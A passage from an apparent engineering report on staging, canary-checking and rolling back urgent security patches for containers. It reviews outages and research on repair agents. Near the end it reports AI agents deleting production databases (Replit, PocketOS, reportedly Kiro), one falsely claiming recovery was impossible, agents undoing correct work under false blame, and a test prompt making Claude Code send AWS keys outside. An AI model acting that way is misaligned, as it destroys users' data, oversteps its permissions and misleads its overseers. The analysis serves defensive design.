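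Missing data can have the same effect, since a canary that receives no requests has no failures. By default, Spinnaker excludes measurements that have no data from the score, although the canary fails if at least half of its measurements have no data. The shop should mark the important measurements as required. Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery* shows how a team can make missing data count as a success, a failure or an inconclusive result. An inconclusive result pauses the release until a person decides. On a Saturday night, that could leave most of the shop's containers unpatched until Monday, so the pause needs an alarm that wakes somebody or a time limit after which the old version returns.

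Flagger, another Kubernetes add-on, works more simply. In an example in Flagger's *Deployment Strategies*, it raises the canary's share of traffic by two percentage points every minute, checking the canary each time. When the share reaches 50%, after at least 25 minutes, Flagger replaces the remaining copies. If a check fails, Flagger holds the share where it is. After ten failed checks, which take at least ten minutes, it returns all the traffic to the old version.

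If the shop took 600 orders an hour, the canary would handle about 65 orders in those 25 minutes. A fault in one order in a hundred would have only a 48% chance of appearing before every customer got the new version. The shop would need to wait longer between steps.

Flagger's *Metrics Analysis* lists two built-in checks, and neither uses a control group. In the example settings, at least 99% of requests must succeed and 99% of responses must take no more than half a second. A fault that raises errors from 0.1% to 1% would be exactly at the first limit, so random variation would decide whether each check passed. The example limit for Argo Rollouts is 95%, which would let the fault through every time. A team that copies these settings without adjusting them to its own service could miss a tenfold rise in errors.

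Comparing the canary with a control group can miss a fault that affects both. If the canary fills the shared database with unreadable records, the old version may fail on them too, and the comparison will show no difference. Checking the canary against fixed limits as well covers this case.

Security patches complicate the comparison, because a repaired version is supposed to refuse some requests. If attackers are sending malicious files to the shop, the canary will reject more of them than the control group does. A check that counts these rejections as errors would restore the vulnerable version. Web servers use separate ranges of codes for requests they refuse and for their own failures, and Google suggests leaving some refusals out of the comparison. But the shop shouldn't ignore all refusals, since a bad patch may also reject customers' valid files. It could keep the rejected uploads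 and have the old version read them in isolation.

Overlapping releases also cause confusion. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. If the nightly rebuild and an urgent patch reach the order service together, the pipeline should hold back the rebuild.

### Amazon's waits and the three-day deadline

AWS gives minimum waits for a typical pipeline. It waits at least one hour after the single-machine stage, at least 12 hours after the first region, and at least two to four hours after each later group of regions. Taking three hours as typical and assuming five later groups gives this timetable:

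| Stage | Wait afterwards | Hours since the start |
|---|---|---|
| One machine in the first region | 1 hour | 1 |
| The rest of the first region | 12 hours | 13 |
| Five further groups of regions | 3 hours each | 28 |

This is a lower limit. AWS also waits an hour after the single-machine stage in each later group, which brings the total to 33 hours, and it adds waits for individual zones. Most teams don't allow releases to start at night or at weekends, when engineers take longer to respond, and many exclude Fridays too. With these delays, AWS says a change typically takes four or five business days to reach every region.

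The bare 28 or 33 hours would fit within CISA's three-day deadline, but four or five business days would not. The biggest obstacle is often the rule that releases can begin only during working hours. If the three days start at six on a Friday evening and releases can't begin until nine on Monday morning, only nine hours are left. An urgent patch needs an exception to this rule and an engineer on call in case the automatic rollback fails.

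A 28-hour release is too slow if a working exploit exists within a day, as one did for PaperCut. A half-finished release gives little protection, because an attacker can keep sending the malicious file until it reaches an old container.

It makes sense to shorten the later waits first. By then the patch has run in a quiet region and a busy one, and the team learns less from each further region. The 12-hour wait can also be shorter on a busy service. At 50 requests a second, the canary handles 180,000 requests in its first hour, and a fault that affects one request in 10,000 would occur about 18 times. The remaining hours mostly catch faults that depend on time, such as memory that slowly fills up or a nightly job that crashes. The team can look for some of these before the release by running the nightly job on a copy of the data.

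For a large service, an urgent timetable might look like this:

| Stage | Ordinary wait | Urgent wait |
|---|---|---|
| One container | 1 hour | 10 minutes and at least 30,000 requests |
| The rest of the first region | 12 hours | 1 hour |
| A busy region | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| Four further groups of regions | 3 hours each | 10 minutes each |
| Total | 28 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The team should keep the single-container (canary) stage even when attackers are active. In the earlier cost example, 2% of patches are harmful and each does $20,000 of damage in a staged release. If the canary limits the damage to 5% of customers, releasing the same patch to everyone at once would do $400,000 of damage, so staging saves an average of $7,600 per patch. An attack would cost $500,000, so an hour with the canary is worthwhile unless the chance of an attack in that hour is above about 1.5%.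 This assumes that the canary reveals the fault within the hour. If attacks are already under way, the chance could well be higher, and then a ten-minute stage is better than an hour-long one or none.

AWS also shortens the waits for urgent changes, but only after some of its most senior engineers have examined the change and its risks. The team allows only the smallest possible change into the pipeline and watches the release. An organisation that wants to release urgent patches unattended has to do the work of reviewing and watching beforehand, by deciding which classes of patch may use the faster timetable and testing its alarms against faults it has introduced deliberately.

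Longer waits would not catch every fault. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service began to fail, and the outage lasted almost 18 hours, according to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026). *Microsoft’s outage started with a fix* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces the outage to a fix that Microsoft had shipped months earlier. By the company's account, summarised in Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), the July update contained a defect that had no effect until Microsoft moved traffic from its Teams service to other servers while 14% of the gateway capacity was missing. No practical bake time lasts four months, so a team has a better chance of finding such a fault by deliberately moving traffic and removing capacity in a test.

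The outage added to an existing worry about hurried patches. Former security officials have warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause more downtime if people aren't careful (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

### How an automatic update disconnected Datadog's machines

Staged release protects only against changes that go through it. *2023-03-08 incident* (Bernaille, 2023) describes a careful staged process at Datadog, a company that monitors other companies' software. Engineers tried an update on experimental systems, then on one test cluster (a group of nodes that Kubernetes manages together), then on a few more, and then on all the test clusters. Next they updated one production cluster in the smallest region, then a second, then the rest of that region, before moving to other regions. They waited from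 a week to a month between steps.

Datadog applied security patches in the same way, by replacing its nodes with new ones. But the nodes ran Ubuntu, and Ubuntu's own updater was still on with its default settings. Every day between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC, it installed any security updates it had downloaded. Datadog had never chosen to rely on the updater, but had left it on because it had never caused trouble.

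On 7 March 2023 Ubuntu released a security patch for systemd, the software that starts and manages other programs on most Linux machines. The next morning the updater on Datadog's machines installed it, which restarted every part of systemd, including the service that manages network settings. The version of that service Datadog was using deletes any routing rules it doesn't recognise when it starts. Routing rules tell a machine where to send network traffic. The restart deleted the rules that a program called Cilium had added for Datadog's containers, and the machines lost their network connection.

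More than 60% of Datadog's machines went offline within an hour, according to Bernaille. *Failure is inevitable*, a later company account by de Vesine, Thomas and Kowalewski, puts the loss at 50% to 60% of its Kubernetes nodes. Either way, tens of thousands of machines went offline, across five regions and three cloud providers. Datadog had built the regions without direct connections so that a fault in one couldn't spread to the others, but they all used the same updater, set by default to run at the same hour.

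The fault had been present for months. In November 2022, Datadog began gradually moving production to Ubuntu 22.04, the release with the new behaviour. The gradual move didn't reveal the fault because, when a node starts, the network service runs before Cilium has added its rules, so it has no rules to delete. Lê-Quôc (2023) points out in *2023-03-08 Incident* that rebooting a node doesn't reveal the fault either. It appears only if the network service restarts on a node that is already working, and a systemd update was the one ordinary event that caused this. Ubuntu had not released a systemd security patch since at least September 2022, before the move began.

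Months of bake time had therefore tested the new system but never an update to it. The shop could have the same gap in its testing if it tests each patch on freshly started containers or nodes but installs it on nodes that are already running.

Datadog's monitoring raised an alarm three minutes after the first faulty update. If the updates were spread evenly over the hour, only about 3% of the machines had failed by then. An automatic stop at that moment could have prevented most of the later failures. But each machine ran its own updater, and no central program could pause the rest. A random delay spreads the load on the download servers but isn't a staged release, because nothing checks the first machines before the others update.

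The outcome depended on the cloud provider. On Google Cloud and Azure, the disconnected machines kept running, and Datadog recovered them and the data on their disks by restarting them. AWS checks whether machines have a working connection and, in the kind of group Datadog used, deletes and replaces any that fail the check. By 08:00 it had replaced about 60% of the machines in one region.

At first Datadog thought its AWS region was in the best condition. Services that stored nothing, such as web pages, mostly came back quickly on the new machines. But many of its databases and queues kept their data on disks inside the old machines, and AWS had deleted those disks when it replaced the machines. Datadog normally keeps copies on several machines, which works well when one fails but not when more than half fail within an hour, so it had to rebuild data from backups or process it again. De Vesine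 and colleagues say Datadog permanently lost a limited amount of customer data, some of it because the only copy was in the memory or on the disk of a machine that AWS had replaced.

Nodes, like containers, are safe to replace automatically only if their data is stored elsewhere. Automatic replacement also needs a limit, because it only helps when the fault is in the nodes themselves. That is probably the case when a few fail, but if a tenth of them fail within ten minutes, the cause is probably something they share, and replacing them may destroy data without fixing anything. The shop could set its system so that, after two or three failures in an hour, it stops replacing nodes that hold data and calls an engineer.

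Customers could load Datadog's web pages again after about three hours, and all services were working after 27 hours. The company switched off Ubuntu's updater everywhere, which it says did not weaken security because its own process already delivered the same patches. It also configured the network service not to change unfamiliar rules, and searched for other forgotten updaters.

Human approval might not have helped much. An engineer asked to approve a small security patch from a trusted supplier would probably have said yes, and the equivalent patch was harmless on Ubuntu 20.04. Releasing the patch to one cluster first would have exposed the problem with a small fraction of the disruption.

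### How switching off a test tool caused an outage at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries web traffic for many sites and filters out attacks. In late 2025 it was protecting its customers from a critical flaw in React, a widely used library for building web pages. Its firewall could examine only the first 128 kilobytes of a request, so engineers began gradually releasing a change that raised the limit to one megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025).

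During the release, Cloudflare's engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off on 5 December. They used a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds instead of in stages.

The switch triggered a bug that had been in Cloudflare's older software for years. The tool relied on a firewall rule that ran a further set of rules. When the rule was switched off, the software correctly skipped that set but then tried to read its results, which did not exist, so it returned an error to the customer instead of a web page. Engineers followed the approved procedure and had often used this switch on faulty rules, but never on a rule of this type.

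The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Sites that accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles stopped working. Automatic alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50, and engineers reversed the change at 09:11. The outage lasted 25 minutes.

The urgent security measure had gone through the staged process, but a minor change made to support it had not. The engineers had reason to think the minor change was harmless. A canary is most useful in this situation because no one has to guess which changes are dangerous. If the change had first gone to a single server running the older software, that server would have started returning errors almost at once.

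Cloudflare had a longer outage on 18 November, when an automatic update to its bot detection system spread through the same fast channel. It had already planned to add stages to that channel but hadn't finished. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), new software went first to employees, then to growing shares of customers, and was rolled back automatically if something looked wrong, but settings had no such protection. In Google's experience, new software and changes to settings cause most incidents, so a process that covers only software leaves out a large part of the risk.

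The company has since closed this gap. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reported in May that the work was complete and included a new tool for releasing settings safely. Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage on 20 February to a change, made under the same plan, that automated a task people had been doing by hand.

The shop's settings, network rules and feature switches, including the one that turns off file uploads, may also take effect everywhere at once. The upload switch is the shop's quickest defence against an attack, so the shop should test it beforehand and, when it has to use it, try it on one container for a minute first. An unattended pipeline shouldn't be able to turn on Flagger's emergency setting, which skips the analysis and sends a new version to every customer once its containers are healthy.

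## Rolling back, rolling forward or taking the service offline

When an ordinary release fails, the pipeline should restore the old image, since customers were using it without trouble before the release. When a security patch fails, restoring the old image also restores the flaw, and attackers can use the published patch to find it. Rolling forward keeps the flaw closed but requires a new version that doesn't exist yet. Taking the service offline stops the attacks but also prevents customers from using it.

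### Four facts to check before rolling back

The choice depends on four facts:

- whether attackers are already using the flaw, against anyone
- whether they can reach this service
- whether the old version can read the current data
- whether a temporary block, such as a filter or a disabled feature, would cover the flaw while the old version runs

| Can the old version read the data? | Is the flaw both exploited and reachable? | Would a block cover it? | What to do |
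|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Either | Roll back, and release a corrected patch before the deadline |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Switch on the block, then roll back |
| Yes | Yes | No | Roll forward, and until then either run the faulty version or go offline |
| No | Either | Either | Roll forward in the same way |

Most failed patches belong in the first row, because attackers never use most flaws. In the earlier cost example, going back to the old version costs about $35 an hour on average, and a shop with a broken checkout would lose far more than that by delaying the rollback.

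CISA's catalogue can list a flaw weeks after attacks begin, so the team should treat a flaw as exploited once a working exploit is public. The pipeline can check whether an earlier version will work with the current data by using its record of the oldest version that is safe to restore. Two-phase deployment makes it more likely that the earlier version will work.

### Temporary blocks

A filter in front of the service can reject requests that look like the attack. It is quick to install, but it may miss variants of the published exploit. Switching off the vulnerable feature is more reliable if nothing else in the program calls the same code. Network isolation allows only named users or services to connect, which suits an internal reporting tool better than an online shop.

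An attacker may get past the block, so dividing the system in advance also helps, for example by denying the order service access to the full customer list. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on AI models that find and exploit flaws, recommends such separation until a fix is in place. It found no study that had tested such defences against AI-driven attackers.

A block can also go inside the program. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, 2026) had an AI model write a guard instead of a repair. The system uses a crash to work out which area of memory the program should have stayed inside. Just before the dangerous step, it inserts a check that stops the program if it is about to leave that area. On 101 real flaws, the system's first attempts blocked the known exploit 47.6% more often than those of the best competing repair agent. One competitor had stopped an exploit by changing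 the test program and left the vulnerable library unchanged.

The guard works only for this type of memory error, and an attacker can still crash the program at will. Kubernetes restarts a crashed container but waits longer after repeated crashes, so a persistent attacker could keep the service down. Even so, rolling back to the old image with a guard would be safer than rolling back to the old image alone, if a person has read the guard's few lines beforehand.

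### Two bad patches with different answers

Suppose the repaired file-reading library uses so much memory that containers crash and a third of checkouts fail, while attackers are using the original flaw against other shops. The format of the order records hasn't changed, and the shop can manage without uploads for a few days, so it should switch off uploads, send the malicious file to confirm that the service refuses it, and only then roll back to the old image. It must also hold any customer files still waiting in a queue, because the old version would open them.

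Now suppose the flaw is in the library that decodes every web request. Attackers are using it, there is no feature to switch off, and a filter would miss some variants of the attack. The patched version works except that it rejects gift cards, which customers use for 2% of orders. At 600 orders an hour and $10 profit per order, that fault costs $120 an hour. If the old version had a 5% chance each hour of an attack costing $500,000, rolling back would cost an average of $25,000 an hour. The shop should keep the patched version, tell customers that gift cards are unavailable, and roll forward.

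If the patched version instead charged every customer the wrong price, at a cost of $15 an order, leaving it running would cost $9,000 an hour, while going offline would cost $6,000 in lost profit. The shop should therefore close until the repair is ready and show customers a plain page from a different server. Rolling back to the old version would be cheaper than closing only if the chance of an attack were below 1.2% an hour.

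### Who may decide

A fixed program can make most of these decisions if people have prepared for them. The description of each urgent release should include the version to return to and the block that must be switched on before rolling back. When an alarm goes off, the program switches on the block, replays the exploit to check that the block works, and then rolls back. Ordinary rollback rules, such as the examples for Argo Rollouts and Flagger, use only measurements like errors and response times, so they could restore a flaw that attackers are using.

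An on-call engineer should decide whether to keep a faulty version running or take the service offline, because the right choice depends on how the fault affects customers. If no engineer responds within ten minutes, the program can follow a default that the business chose in advance.

Rolling back uses an image that has already run in production. If an agent instead writes a new fix during the outage, the shop gets unreviewed code when people are most tempted to cut the tests short. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer systems, distinguishes low-risk actions with well-tested rollback from high-risk ones such as changing a database's structure. In its approach, the agent proposes an action and the surrounding system decides whether to permit it. A patch written during an outage is high-risk because nobody has tested undoing it.

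An agent may also give in to pressure to undo a good patch. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 AI models on 365 tasks in which the work was correct but a later message or file wrongly blamed it for a failure. The agent had no access to the facts it needed to check the claim, so it should have left the work alone and asked for evidence. The worst model damaged correct work in 60% of runs. In one case, an agent recognised that removing a security certificate would disable encrypted connections, and removed it anyway. An automatic check outside the model cut the harm by 74%. An agent at the shop could revert a security patch because an engineer blamed it for a fault at the payment provider.

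Agents that fix the faulty code instead of rolling back can do well in small tests. *Executable Ground Truth* (Dhatri C and Yashwanth) gave six models five incidents each. The agent had to read the logs and edit the source code, and a test then reproduced the incident to check the fix. Three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, each fixed all five. The other three fixed one each, mostly because they never finished. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. Nobody seems to have tested rollback-only agents and code-writing agents on the same incidents, so there is no direct evidence on which does less harm.

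### STRATUS and undo for agents

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a research system whose agents may experiment with repairs as long as they can undo each step. One agent detects a failure and another diagnoses it, and neither can change anything. A third makes the repairs and a fourth reverses them. An attempt goes as follows:

1. STRATUS records the state of the system and how severe the failure is.
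2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent may make changes.
3. STRATUS measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If the severity has risen, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. The repair agent can then try another plan, with at most nine retries.

STRATUS blocks any command that it can't reverse or replaces it with one it can. Instead of deleting a file, for example, it moves the file to a backup area. It calculates severity as

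μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service commitments, such as promised response times, and L the number of unhealthy nodes. The weights are positive numbers that the operator chooses, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 on the way to 11, so STRATUS keeps it. In another, a bad image raises it from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change. The guarantee covers only the state after each attempt, so customers can still suffer while the severity is at 22 or 30.

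Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 problems in one set of tests, against 6 for the best rival. On the same problems, it solved only 2 without retries, and 3 when it could retry but not undo its changes, apparently because failed repairs left the system harder to fix. In a second set, it solved 9 of 18 problems, but 8 of those solutions relied on restarting containers, which worked because the simulated faults didn't survive a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults.

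The proof that severity never ends up above its starting point holds only if a single agent makes changes at a time, undo restores the earlier state exactly, and each attempt has a limited number of commands. It also doesn't cover changes from other causes, such as an attacker or a surge in traffic.

For security patches, the main weakness of STRATUS is that its severity formula doesn't count vulnerabilities. Suppose a faulty patch sets off four alerts and breaks two service commitments, each with a weight of 1. Restoring the old image would lower the severity from 6 to 0, so STRATUS would keep the rollback even if attackers were exploiting the flaw that the patch fixed. The shop could add 10 to the severity for every exploited flaw that attackers can reach. Rolling back would then raise the severity from 6 to 10, and STRATUS would reverse it. If the shop switched off uploads first, attackers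 couldn't reach the flaw and the rollback could stay.

### Later tests and alternatives

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, some of whom had worked on STRATUS, retested it on 90 problems with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test | STRATUS | Claude Code, same model |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | 78.5% | 75.6% |
| All problems, with unrelated minor faults | 61.1% | 76.3% |
| New types of failure | 59.0% | 74.4% |
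| New types of failure, with unrelated minor faults | 30.8% | 76.9% |

Claude Code, which lacks STRATUS's undo system, did about as well overall and much better when other, minor faults were present, as they usually are in production. An undo system should also limit the damage from unsuccessful attempts, but the table shows only how often each agent ended the failure. In runs without the minor faults, STRATUS still ended the failure 62% of the time when its diagnosis was wrong. An agent that can stop errors without understanding them might do so by removing a security patch.

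*Rebooting Microreboot* (Bindschaedler, 2026) limits agents to seven actions: restart a service, drain its traffic, restore the traffic, cut off a failing service, limit requests, change the number of copies and restore an earlier configuration. None of these involves writing code. A small fixed program checks every plan and blocks irreversible actions unless a person authorises them separately.

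With unrestricted tools, an agent based on GPT-4 caused harm in 27 of 30 live tests. Harm meant making response times or error rates more than 10% worse for more than 30 seconds. Agents limited to the seven actions caused no harm in 80 tests, though the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The test systems were small, and Bindschaedler excludes deliberate attacks on the agent. With the restricted agent, some services that Kubernetes could restart in 10 seconds took 23, because the AI model needed 13 seconds to decide.

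Neither design fully handles people or other programs changing the same system. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent trying to delete a virtual machine while another tries to replace it. The first may keep retrying until it deletes the replacement. The same could happen if an agent rolled back the order service while the nightly rebuild was redeploying it. Li and colleagues are building a system that checks each request against a shared record of planned changes before the cloud provider receives it.

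The assumption that rollback undoes a change exactly also looks optimistic. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in AI agents and the software that runs them. Only 19 described a full recovery, including one of the 15 that involved rollback. One user found that a command to revert an agent's edits left those of its helper agents in place. These figures are not failure rates, because people mostly file reports when something breaks. Most of the systems were also coding tools. But none of the 38 products in use offered a way to reverse an agent's effects on outside systems, such as a card payment.

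### Restarting containers during an attack

A rollback replaces the running containers, so it also removes any program that an intruder has left inside them. Some systems restart containers solely to do this. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks* (Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues, 2026) tests one from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. A helper program beside each container intercepts Kubernetes' regular health checks. When the helper has detected signs of both a break-in and malicious code, it stops reporting the container as healthy, and Kubernetes starts a clean copy from the same image.

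The researchers attacked a deliberately vulnerable web application in two ways, ten times each. The system took about 3 to 4 seconds to detect an attack and 9 to 10 seconds to restart the container. Every attack succeeded at first, and every restart removed the malicious code. A person had written the attack scripts, and each run contained only two rounds, so this is weak evidence of how the system would perform against a determined AI-driven attacker.

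Gijsen and colleagues used a mathematical model to study longer attacks on four copies of a service. If an attacker took over a container within a minute and spread to the others within 15 seconds, a check every three seconds kept at least three copies clean and running on average. If the first takeover took ten minutes, a check every 18 seconds was enough.

The tests also revealed two delays that a persistent attacker could exploit. The helper program ignored a second use of the same attack technique within 60 seconds, to avoid overreacting. After five restarts, Kubernetes began delaying further ones, because it treats frequent restarts as a sign of a broken program.

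Restarting removes the intruder from the container but leaves the flaw in the image, so the same attack works on the clean copy. Gijsen and colleagues say the cycle of attack and restart could continue indefinitely unless somebody patches the application or blocks the attack. The restart also doesn't cancel a database password the intruder copied in those first 13 seconds. After a rollback, an engineer might see that a suspicious program has gone and think the attack is over, although the rollback has restored the flaw that let the intruder in.

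Patching closes the flaw, but an intruder who has already reached the node or the database can stay there. The shop therefore needs to deploy the patch, replace any passwords the container held, and check the systems the container could reach.

### Reddit's upgrade with no way back

On 14 March 2023, Reddit upgraded one of its clusters to Kubernetes 1.24, and the site stopped working. It was down for 314 minutes, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Interesting Learnings from Outages (Real-World Engineering Challenges #10)*. Engineers joined the incident call within three minutes.

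Reddit's explanation, quoted in the forum post *Reddit had an outage recently and they posted a post mortem*, is that Kubernetes had removed a label containing the word "master". Reddit used the label to select the nodes for its route reflectors, programs that help the other nodes learn where to send traffic. Kubernetes had replaced that word with "control-plane" some versions earlier, and version 1.24 deleted the old label even from running clusters.

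Reddit couldn't just reinstall the previous version of Kubernetes. Geek Cookbook's *How a Kubernetes 1.24 upgrade broke Reddit for > 5h* (2023) quotes the company's account that Kubernetes has no supported downgrade procedure. An upgrade automatically converts Kubernetes' own stored data, and nobody has defined the reverse conversion, so going back means restoring a backup. The engineers had to choose between a lengthy restore and looking for the fault while the site was down. Putting the label back might have been quick, but they would first have had to find out that it was missing.

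The old container images didn't help, because the fault was in the system that runs the containers. A person should approve an upgrade like this, even when it is meant to fix a security flaw. The shop could make the upgrade reversible by using the blue-green method on whole clusters, moving its services one at a time to the upgraded cluster. Both clusters would have to be able to use the same databases.

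### CrowdStrike's withdrawn update

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes an update, released at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, that was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The update gave new settings to the security company's Falcon sensor, a program that watches Windows machines for attacks, and crashed about 8.5 million machines.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* told customers that machines without problems needed no action. But many affected machines crashed each time they started, before they could fetch the corrected file, so technicians had to repair them one by one.

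Containers would not have prevented the crashes. The sensor works inside the operating system, so it would have brought down every container on a node at once, and rolling back the container images would not have helped. An orchestrator could have restarted the containers on healthy nodes, but there might have been none left if every node had the same sensor.

But recovery could have been faster if the nodes were as disposable as the containers. After 05:27, a program could have replaced the crashed nodes with new ones, which would have fetched the corrected file. Before then, the new nodes might have fetched the faulty file and crashed too. Any node with a database on its own disk would still have needed manual repair, because replacing the node could destroy the data, as happened in the Datadog outage.

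A similar fault in an ordinary program inside a container would usually crash only that container. But rollback would work only if the faulty settings were part of the image or the shop had pinned them to a specific version. If the program downloads the latest settings whenever it starts, the old image will download the faulty ones too. The rollback software should run on separate machines that don't receive the update at the same time, or it may crash along with the service it is supposed to restore.

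## Limiting the agent's authority over production

Undoing a bad patch requires something to go back to, such as an old image, readable data or a backup. An agent with broad permissions can delete all of these. Agents have deleted live databases that nobody asked them to touch. As far as the companies involved have said, none of those agents was installing a security patch, but a patching agent could easily have the same permissions.

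### Replit's deleted database

Replit lets people build applications by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build one. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

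The agent then falsely told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature couldn't help because every version of the database was gone. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's post saying the rollback worked, while Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. A team with a written recovery procedure would not need to ask the agent whether its data could be recovered.

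Development and production shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so the agent's permission to delete test data also let it delete live data. The freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr says Replit had no means of enforcing it. A separate production database that the agent couldn't write to would have prevented the loss. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced one within 72 hours.

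Replit now prevents its agent from modifying the production database and lets it read a copy. The agent's changes to the structure of the development database still reach production once the owner approves them and publishes the application. If the agent has renamed a column and the owner doesn't confirm that the change is a rename, Replit drops the column's data. An owner who clicks through the questions without reading them could therefore lose data.

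### The Kiro outage at AWS

In mid-December 2025, an AWS service that helps customers track their spending stopped working. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. The newspaper's sources said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

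Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had "a role with broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon has neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.

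The two sides disagree about who was to blame but largely agree about permissions. The Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval. If Kiro did delete the environment, a role without permission to delete production systems would have stopped it, whoever made the mistake. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that the company didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule applies to agents.

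Amazon gave a similar explanation for a later group of incidents, and said only one of them involved AI. According to Fortune (2026), the company said publicly that its systems had let a user's error have "broader impact than it should have".

Kiro's reported choice to delete and recreate should worry anyone who runs containers. That is the normal way to repair a container, and an agent might try it on something that isn't disposable.

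### What happened to PocketOS's backups

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms and kept its database with Railway, a hosting company. An agent deleted that database on 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *PocketOS*). The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a programming tool, and working in a test environment. When a credential there didn't match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a key that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. The agent used the key to delete the production volume with one command, which took nine seconds.

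Railway stored each volume's backups in the volume itself, so the recent backups seemed to be lost too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment company kept billing them.

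More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the command made the backups look unavailable in the company's control panel. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and the recovered data probably came from there. The agent had therefore not destroyed every recent copy, although Crane reasonably believed at the time that it had.

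Other customers can't rely on such a rescue. When the user docrocket-mad later asked for help on Railway's forum (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*), someone replied that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made backups.

Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a key. Abdelwahab says narrower keys existed but admits that the easiest one to create had more access than the job needed. Both may be partly right, because the ordinary keys Abdelwahab describes can be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but not to particular actions within it. A key for managing production web addresses might still have been able to delete production storage.

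A delay would also have saved the database. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

| Incident | Permission that allowed the damage | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Write access to a database that held both test and live data | A separate production database that the agent can only read |
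| Kiro, as reported | An engineer's overly broad role, with no second approval | A role for the agent that can't delete production systems |
| PocketOS | An account-wide key in a file that the agent could read | A key that can only change web addresses, or a delay before deletion |

### A separate identity and short-lived keys

Each agent needs its own account, separate from that of the engineer who started it. The operator can then give the agent fewer permissions than the engineer has, and withdraw them without locking the engineer out. The logs will also show whether the agent or the engineer made a change, which would have helped to settle the argument over Kiro.

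Anthropic does something similar in Cowork, its agent for office work. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. The machine gets a key with limited permissions for a single session, and Anthropic can cancel it without affecting the user's own access. PatchPilot likewise keeps its credentials in the controller.

Keys should also expire quickly, perhaps after an hour. The PocketOS key would have been useless to the agent if it had expired soon after someone used it to set up a web address. But expiry doesn't prevent misuse of a fresh key, since an agent needs only seconds to delete a database.

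An agent that can read credentials can also leak them. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into running a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but told Claude Code to read the AWS keys on the colleague's machine and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, Anthropic's defences inside the model detected nothing unusual. The company concludes that only limits on the agent's access to files and network connections would have prevented the leak.

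### Permission to propose an image

The shop's patching agent only needs to propose new images. It can edit the configuration file that names the image and open a pull request. A fixed release program, with its own account, then applies merged changes to the cluster. The agent needs no access to production except perhaps a read-only account for examining errors. Even read-only access needs care. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* explains that an account allowed to list secrets can also read their contents.

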